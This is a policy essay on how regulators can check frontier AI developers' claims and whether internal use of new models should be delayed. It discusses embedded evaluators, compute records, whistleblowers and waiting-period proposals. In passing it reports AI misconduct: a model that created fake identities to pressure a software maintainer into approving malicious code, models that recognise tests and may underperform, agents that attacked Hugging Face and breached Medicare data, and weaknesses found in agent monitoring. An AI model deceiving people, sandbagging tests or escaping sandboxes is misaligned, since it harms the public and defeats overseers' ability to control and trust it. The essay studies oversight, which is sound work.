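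In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September and called on governments to require them at other frontier companies. He wants the evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models.

On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about their use and speak directly to employees. There are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

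METR's team came next. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), its six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, also names SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face.

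The terms are better than those of METR's earlier work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that gave Anthropic a veto, although Anthropic didn't use it or ask for any redactions.

| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, published 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part of it |
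| Assessment of acceleration, published 5 November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information |
| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Company laptops, offices and internal tools | No veto; can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |

The narrow categories include customer data, privileged legal advice and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. The value of the new terms depends on how Anthropic interprets the categories. If it counts estimates of algorithmic progress as information about model architectures, the next assessment could have much the same gaps as the last.

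### Are they like bank supervisors?

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Both work alongside employees and see records that the public can't. But a bank supervisor works for the government, and the bank can't remove one for asking unwelcome questions.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and too many ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

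Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms, but later events support part of the criticism. One member of the assessment team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

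METR criticised Anthropic despite their ties, but an evaluator that knows it can lose its access may soften a finding without anyone noticing. A law could fix this by requiring developers to admit evaluators and forbidding them to dismiss an evaluator over an unwelcome result. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among its five principles for legislation.

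Evaluators who are both expert and independent are also hard to find. People who understand frontier models well enough to assess them tend to know the people who build them, and could often work for the same companies. A strict ban on social ties might leave few qualified evaluators. Regulators could instead rotate evaluators, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its resident inspectors.

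An evaluator paid by the developer it checks has a different conflict of interest. METR avoids fees by relying on donations, but this limits its size. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture but admits that pooled or government funding would be better. An industry can pay for its supervision without choosing the supervisors. For example, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gets most of its money from fees that banks have to pay. Frontier developers could similarly pay into a common fund, and a government body could assign the evaluators.

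Evaluators also have to keep secrets, sometimes for several competitors at once. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. This secrecy protects the developer but leaves fewer colleagues to catch a mistake.

Attackers have a reason to target an organisation that holds such information. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a part METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

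An evaluator with independence and legal authority can still find a problem that nobody fixes. Bank supervisors identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 but did not push the bank hard enough to fix them. Embedded evaluators could tell a regulator that experts were reviewing fewer and fewer changes to a model's training, but someone with the power to intervene would have to act.

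### Tests by a government institute

A government institute can test the model itself instead of relying on the developer's scores. It can give every company's model the same test, and its staff can work with classified information about weapons. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has tested Claude Mythos 5. Bot Mutiny relays Anthropic's account of one of the institute's tests, in which the model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, but government testers evidently need strong containment too.

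A test shows the least that a model can do. If Alder 5 breaks into 31 of 50 programs, any claim that it can't is false. If it breaks into none, the cause may be poor instructions, too few tools or too little computing power. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reckons that companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. An institute on a modest budget could easily miss what 10,000 agents can do together.

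A model may also underperform if it recognises a test. In November 2026 a project listed in METR's *Notes* examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Testers should therefore compare a model's results with its record in real work, but only the company has that record.

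An institute also can't test a model that it doesn't know about. A developer could submit Alder 4, pass every test and keep Alder 5 secret. Testing can refute a claim about a submitted model, but other methods have to establish that the developer has disclosed all its models.

### Internal records

Auditors can look for undisclosed models in records that employees made for other reasons, because even a hidden model would have needed computing time, storage and people to work on it. To conceal it, a developer would have to alter all these records consistently.

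Records can also show when a company began using a model internally. Brinsa points out that one of the most useful facts in METR's assessment was the date when most Anthropic employees got access to each model. With that date, a regulator could place an unreleased model on the same timeline as public ones and measure the gap between internal and public models directly, rather than guessing from a spending chart as Willison did.

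METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. It also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported it. A claim can be true even when the developer's evidence for it is poor, so auditors should judge the claim and the evidence separately.

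Reviewers can check claims more easily if they can read the full document as well as the public one. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what was redacted.

Most such reviews assume the developer is honest. An auditor who sees only documents the developer selects can spot an inconsistency but may never see the record that matters. Random checks like those biosafety reviewers use would help, as long as the auditor chooses the sample.

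### Computing-use records

Training a frontier model takes so many chips for so long that a developer can hardly hide it from whoever supplies them. If the developer rents its chips, an auditor can check the cloud company's records without relying on the developer.

The number of operations in a training run is roughly

*C* = *N* × *F* × *u* × *T*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *F* the operations each can perform per second, *u* the share of that speed it achieves in practice and *T* the time in seconds. Suppose the records show that Alder had 20,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that it achieved 40 per cent of that. The most it could have used for training is

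20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10²⁵.

Alder could not have trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold in the state laws during those 90 days, whatever it told the regulator. With 100,000 chips, it could have done so in about a month.

This is one of the few ways to confirm that a developer has not done something, but it limits only the size of a training run, not what the model can do. If better methods make each operation four times as productive in a year, as Amodei has estimated, Alder could match last year's 10²⁶-operation model with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. According to METR's assessment, Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace without faster growth in training compute, so a regulator who watched only compute would have seen nothing unusual.

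Totals also don't show what the chips are used for. A cloud company can count them but can't easily tell whether they are running safety tests, serving customers or training a successor model. To find out, an auditor needs the developer's internal labels and someone who can judge whether those labels are accurate. The check that Anthropic dropped would have needed this kind of information.

### Employees who speak up

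Employees can reveal things that auditors didn't think to ask about. They may know that a model exists, that a manager changed a label, or that a test took place before the date in the report. Their testimony is particularly useful when a company understates what it has, because one person with documents can refute the company's claim that it has no such model.

How likely this is depends on how many people know. Suppose each employee who knows about a false report has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 140 people know, as many as can use Alder 5, the chance that at least one comes forward is

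1 − 0.98¹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.94.

If only five people know, and each has a 2 per cent chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is about 0.10. The 2 per cent is invented, and colleagues influence one another, so the real figures could be very different. But secrecy within a company weakens this check, as do laws like California's that protect only some employees. Broader protection would make each person more likely to speak.

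Silence therefore proves little, especially about a small project. Testimony can also be wrong, because an engineer may know one team well and misjudge the rest, or exaggerate a danger to stop the work. Mills's sources used strong words but gave her no score or date that anyone could check. A regulator should treat such an account as a reason to inspect particular records, and should protect an employee who reports an honest suspicion, even if it turns out to be mistaken.

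### Answers that anyone can check

Volunteers could check the Riemann proof without access to Claude because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. Outsiders can also check a reported software flaw, which the program's developer can reproduce, or a solution to a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check.

Outsiders could send a developer 50 new problems and ask for the answers within an hour, instead of relying on the company to choose its best example. If the unreleased model solved 40 of them and the best public model solved five, the developer would have demonstrated a large lead without giving anyone access. The short deadline would limit how much employees could help, but wouldn't rule it out. Testers would have to write the problems from scratch, because a model may have seen older ones in training. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators'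 expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

This check works well against a company that overstates its model's abilities, but poorly against one that understates them, because the company can deliberately return wrong answers. It is also limited to tasks with checkable answers, so nobody can grade a model's judgement about which experiment to try next as quickly as a proof. Kinniment and colleagues found that capabilities are getting harder to measure even in public models.

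### Matching the method to the claim

A regulator first has to make the claim precise. "We have no model above level X" means little until the developer names the test, the tools and the computing budget, and says whether a model still in training counts. The table assumes the developer has done this.

| Claim | What could confirm it | What could refute it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We have no model above level X" | No single method; computing records, audits and embedded evaluators together can make it likely | One test result, one published proof or one employee with documents | A hidden model, or an ability that the tests didn't bring out |
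| "Our internal model can do X" | A government test, new problems from outsiders or a formal proof | Repeated failure under agreed conditions | How much human help and computing power it needed |
| "We trained nothing above 10²⁶ operations" | Records from cloud companies and chip suppliers | The same records | Chips missing from the records; a very capable model that needed less |
| "Only 140 employees use the model" | Access logs, with entries that an auditor picks at random | One log entry or one employee | Shared accounts, and agents that pass on the model's work |
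| "We use the model only for safety research" | Embedded evaluators who compare usage logs with the work itself | Training code or data that the model produced for its successor | Safety work that also improves capabilities |
| "AI has not doubled the pace of our progress" | An assessment like METR's, with the evidence open to inspection | The same assessment | Wide margins of error and disagreement about the cause |
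| "We have had no serious incidents" | No single method; continuous monitoring and audits of the logs can make it likely | A victim, an employee or a record of an intrusion | Incidents that nobody has noticed |

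## If reporting is not enough, should the internal use of new models be delayed?

METR worked on its assessment of Anthropic for 11 weeks, and OpenAI took about as long to get from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. A careful study of a frontier model can therefore be out of date by the time it is published. Regulators then need time to act on it, and defenders need even longer. Many people in the industry want to slow the research as well as report on it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter from July in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help create ways to pace automated AI development.

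### Information without time

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that AI already moves too fast for institutions and may soon move too fast for the people who build it. He wants society to choose the pace, speeding up when security and resilience are keeping up and slowing down when going faster would overwhelm institutions. Resilience is still his goal, but he thinks the pace of research has to fit how quickly people can build resilience. He admits that nobody yet agrees on what pacing would mean in practice.

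In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). If he is right, and a government warned today takes 14 months to respond, as the White House did with its policy on pathogen research, the response would come two to eight months after the danger, even if the warning was perfectly accurate. Amodei did not calculate this timeline, but a legislature could respond too late even to a much slower danger.

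Delaying internal use helps only if developers use the extra time. OpenAI's staff knew about the alarm on 27 June and let their test continue. Amodei thinks developers would use the time well now. He believes the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers would have learned little from models that couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. Today's models can do both, and he argues that "an extra year or two" of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

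### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei proposed federal legislation to gain some of that time. The proposal has five principles and, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. A developer assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and it publicly discloses serious incidents.
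2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
3. Embedded evaluators work at every frontier developer.
4. A developer waits, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency can lengthen the wait substantially.
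5. A developer can't train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security have improved to match.

California collects summaries of whatever risk assessments a developer makes of its internal models, but does not require a report when training starts. Under the first principle, the invented company Alder would have to assess Alder 5 when training began and again when staff started using it. The second principle would let officials stop the internal use of a model before it does harm, which the state laws do not allow.

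Amodei wants a clear administrative process for such decisions, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power but doubts that any process could avoid contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

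Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further conditions and agrees with both: states could still pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal rules could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

Anthropic has started a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though safety researchers can use it from the first day. Anthropic will have to decide which models count as an advance and which research counts as safety, and some work improves both safety and capability. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei says the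 company may lengthen the wait.

### Why a 60-day wait costs less than 60 days

A waiting period doesn't stop research, because engineers keep using the previous model. Suppose Alder 5 lets Alder's staff work twice as fast as they would without AI, and Alder 6 would let them work two and a half times as fast. During a 60-day wait, they use Alder 5 to do work that would take 120 days without AI. With Alder 6, they would have done 150 days' worth. Once they can use Alder 6, they make up the missing 30 days' worth in 12 days.

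If *w* is the length of the wait, *a* the pace of research with the old model and *b* the pace with the new one, the next model arrives late by

*w* × (1 − *a*/*b*).

A 14-day wait would delay Alder by less than three days. If Alder 6 doubled the pace that Alder 5 made possible, a 60-day wait would delay Alder by 30 days. The delays add up over successive models, and each is longer when the jump between models is larger.

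Multiplying the number of waits by their length overstates the delay, because research can continue with the older model during each wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, on his deliberately generous assumption that no progress would happen during them. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, let research continue with the older model and found that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days, less than half as much.

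The table combines their results with Lifland's, which concern two earlier milestones.

| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The figures differ mainly because they measure delays to different events. A later milestone comes after more waits, so more delay has built up by then. Lifland's figures are also medians from wide distributions, and his longer estimate covers a range of waits, whereas Gould and Bostock chose 60 days.

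All of these results fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for, and they may still overstate the effect of the law he proposes. Lifland assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, and he calls these assumptions generous. Congress is unlikely to pass a law within a month of the essay, and Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities".

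### One family of models

The agreement between the two sets of figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI progress speeds up. If that model exaggerates how much AI helps with research, both sets of figures are wrong in the same way.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much depends on a single assumption. AI researchers need to judge whether a good test score will translate into something useful in the real world. The AI Futures model has AI improve at this kind of judgement as fast as it improves at choosing experiments. ronbodkin built a variant in which it improves only a sixth as fast, since real-world usefulness is hard to measure and therefore hard to train for. The automation of nearly all white-collar work then moved from June 2027 to February 2029.

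Changing that one assumption shifts the date by 20 months, at least four times the delay that Lifland expects from a 60-to-90-day wait. A slower takeoff could make the waits matter more or less. Each new model would improve less on the last, so each wait would slow progress less, but there would be time for more waits. Anyone who shares Narayanan's expectation that the effects will take decades has no reason to accept any of these dates. The calculations are more useful for comparing policies under the same assumptions than for predicting dates.

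Anthropic's other delay does badly in that comparison. It postponed the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where US companies are seldom more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

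But a delay can reduce risk without moving any of these dates. Anthropic says the postponement let it move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That work makes theft of the next model's weights less likely, whether the model arrives two days or two months late.

Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test Claude Mythos Preview before using it widely. METR and Redwood Research needed three weeks to find the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. An exercise that long would fit into a 60-day delay before internal use, but not into a 14-day one.

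A limit on computing power would cause a much longer delay. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that the intelligence explosion would come a year later if developers could use no more than 15 per cent of their computing power for capabilities research from January 2027. The company in its example uses 64 per cent, so it would have to cut the computing power for that research by about three quarters. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates such caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. It ideally favours using both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more lasting benefits, but it favours pushing for just one if that one proved much easier to get adopted.

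### Starting the clock, and checking it

A waiting period needs a definite start, but a model has no single moment of completion, because developers save many versions, called checkpoints, during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint that matches only those exact weights. For a fixed number of days after that, nobody could use the checkpoint for anything except safety tests. The wait would initially be 10 days and might later rise to 90.

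The developer could keep training the model during the wait. annawang considered blocking further training too, but that would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Each checkpoint is compared with the last model that completed its wait, so a series of small improvements would add up until it triggered a new wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

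Hashes can show when a developer declared a model, but not whether its engineers are secretly using it. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any limit on AI research fails if a developer has computing power that nobody effectively monitors. He therefore wants companies to report regularly what they use their chips for, and outside auditors to verify the reports. A waiting period would make reporting more important, because without audited records no regulator could tell whether a company was complying.

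The rule's scope matters as much as its length. Amodei's wait applies to research that makes later models more capable. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test, or the Medicare breach, where the agent was studying medical spending. annawang's broader rule might have prevented the Medicare breach if the model was new at the time, but it too would have allowed the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Waiting periods address the speed of self-improvement and flaws that pass to the next model, but developers would still need secure sandboxes.

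A wait by itself also doesn't satisfy Narayanan's objection to a closed loop. If Alder left its new model idle for 60 days and then let it build the next one with nobody checking the work, the loop would be slower but still closed. People have to examine the model during the wait and keep reviewing what it does afterwards.

### Patel's amendment: release it first

Patel likes the waiting period but would amend it so that no model could help build its successor until ordinary users had had access to it for at least 90 days. A developer could still take as long as it needed to add safeguards before release, and it wouldn't have to release every model. The public version could refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to speed up their own. For example, Anthropic could have used Mythos for its research once Fable had been available for 90 days.

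Delaying internal use would restore much of the evidence that resilience depends on, because outsiders could test a new model and report its faults before the developer used it to help build the next one. Regulators would also no longer have to guess whether a developer was improving its AI with a secret model far better than anything on sale, if auditors could confirm that it was complying.

A delay would give defenders a modest head start. Suppose a defence takes nine months to build, and a developer starts using a model for its own research six months before releasing it. Defenders who start at release would finish 15 months after internal use begins. Under Patel's rule, they would start three months before internal use begins and finish six months after. The rule wouldn't help against theft, which is possible from the day the weights exist.

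The public would learn least about what Mythos can do in cybersecurity and biology, where defenders most need evidence, because Fable's safeguards restrict its use in those fields. Approved organisations with access to Mythos could fill part of the gap if they were free to publish their findings.

The main objection is that some models may be unsafe to release at all. Many of the employees behind Mills's Axios report believe this about their companies' best internal models. Patel replies that a model too dangerous for the public is far too dangerous to build its successor, and compares this to refusing to take a pit bull to the park but leaving it at home with a baby. AdamYedidia likewise argues for taking the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one.

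That is persuasive if the danger is that the model itself will misbehave. If monitors can't catch a model breaking out of a customer's sandbox, developers shouldn't rely on them to guard a data centre. But Patel overstates the case when he says that a developer must solve all the problems of public release anyway. A model that faithfully does what it is told may be safe when 140 vetted engineers use it but dangerous when millions of strangers do, if one of them wants to make a virus. Its developer wouldn't necessarily have to solve that misuse problem before using the model for research.

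Patel's rule could also encourage developers to rush their safeguards against misuse. His waiting period starts at release, so every week spent on better misuse filters would delay the developer's own research by a week. Amodei's starts when training ends, so the company could work on safeguards during the 60 to 90 days it has to wait anyway. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring an outside test of the safeguards before Patel's 90 days began. They would also need an exception for models that the test showed were too easy to misuse, perhaps with a longer wait and access for selected researchers. Each exception would bring back some of the secrecy that Patel wants to end.

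### The three marks of extraordinary intervention

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary if it comes before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. These three criteria offer a way to compare these proposals.

Their examples of past attempts to restrict new technologies include a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing. By the second mark, its first draft was more extraordinary than the version that eventually passed, because it would have made it a crime for anyone to put bomb-making instructions on the internet. The final version applied only to people who knowingly helped with a crime.

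| Proposal | Restricts before harm? | Who bears the burden? | Normal lawmaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators | Barely | The developer | Yes |
| Power to block internal use | Yes, for as long as officials decide | The developer | Yes, if the law limits officials' discretion |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Yes, but briefly | The developer | Yes, until an agency lengthens the wait |
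| Capability thresholds, or a power to block release | Yes, perhaps indefinitely | The developer and its customers, often for what others might do | Yes, if the law sets the thresholds |
| Patel's release rule | Yes, until 90 days after release | The developer, while the public accepts some risk of misuse | Yes |
| Anthropic's 14-day trial | Yes, but the company chose it | Anthropic | No government action |

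All the legal proposals restrict developers to some degree before anyone has proved that their models will cause harm. But the rules on internal use are much better targeted than the release restrictions that Kapoor and Narayanan criticise. A ban on selling a model burdens a company and all its law-abiding customers because a criminal might misuse it, while a waiting period for internal use burdens the company that would be running the risky process. During the wait, customers could keep using the current model and could even buy the new one.

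Kapoor and Narayanan also consider a restriction more extraordinary when resilience could deal with the risk instead. This usually counts against restricting AI, because hospitals can install software patches and laboratories can screen DNA orders. It counts for less here, because no hospital can protect itself against a hidden flaw that passes from one model to the next inside a developer.

The agency's power to lengthen the wait is harder to defend. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that controls on AI tend to grow unless their supporters say where the controls will stop. In August, Lifland and colleagues were already suggesting that developers use only models at least nine months old for AI research. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the newest model would be almost six times as capable as the one in use. That may be wise, but it is a different policy from a 60-day wait, and an agency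 shouldn't be able to move from one to the other by itself. Congress could set an upper limit that the agency couldn't exceed without another vote.

### Too weak, or not needed?

Several critics think that Amodei's proposals are far too mild. Lifland would welcome the waiting period, preferably a longer one, but believes that making the risk very small would take many years. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have the United States resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as it could without losing. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that continuing at full speed has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Christiano would pause improvements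 to frontier methods until security and alignment were ready.

Häggström also objects on moral grounds. Amodei wants the law to require longer waits but won't impose them on Anthropic while competitors carry on, and Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should stop whatever the others do. This follows if Anthropic is on that course, but Christiano's 50 per cent is the kind of personal estimate on which Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to base restrictions. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

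People who think any delay is unjustified can point to its effects on patients and on the race with China. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if AI does speed up medicine, a delay of several months will make some treatments arrive too late for some patients. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months at most. If Chinese developers didn't slow down at all, a four-month delay would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead.

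In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) answers that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, which will matter more as AI does more of the research. Lifland and colleagues add that Chinese companies learn from American models and steal American methods, so slower progress in the United States would leave them less to copy. Both replies are reasonable for a 60-day wait, but they are much less reassuring for a pause of several years, during which China could build more chips of its own.

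Others doubt the danger itself. Parekh recalls that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei's first call to slow down, and that Washington called it a hoax. Naam thinks the self-improvement loop is too weak to sustain itself, which would make limiting its speed pointless.

But if Naam is right, a waiting period would slow research very little. Suppose each new model speeds up research by only 2 per cent compared with the one before. A 60-day wait would then delay the next model by little more than a day. The delay would be substantial only if each model made research much faster, and in that case Naam would be wrong. A cap on computing power, however, would take away three quarters of the example company's capabilities research whether or not the loop existed.
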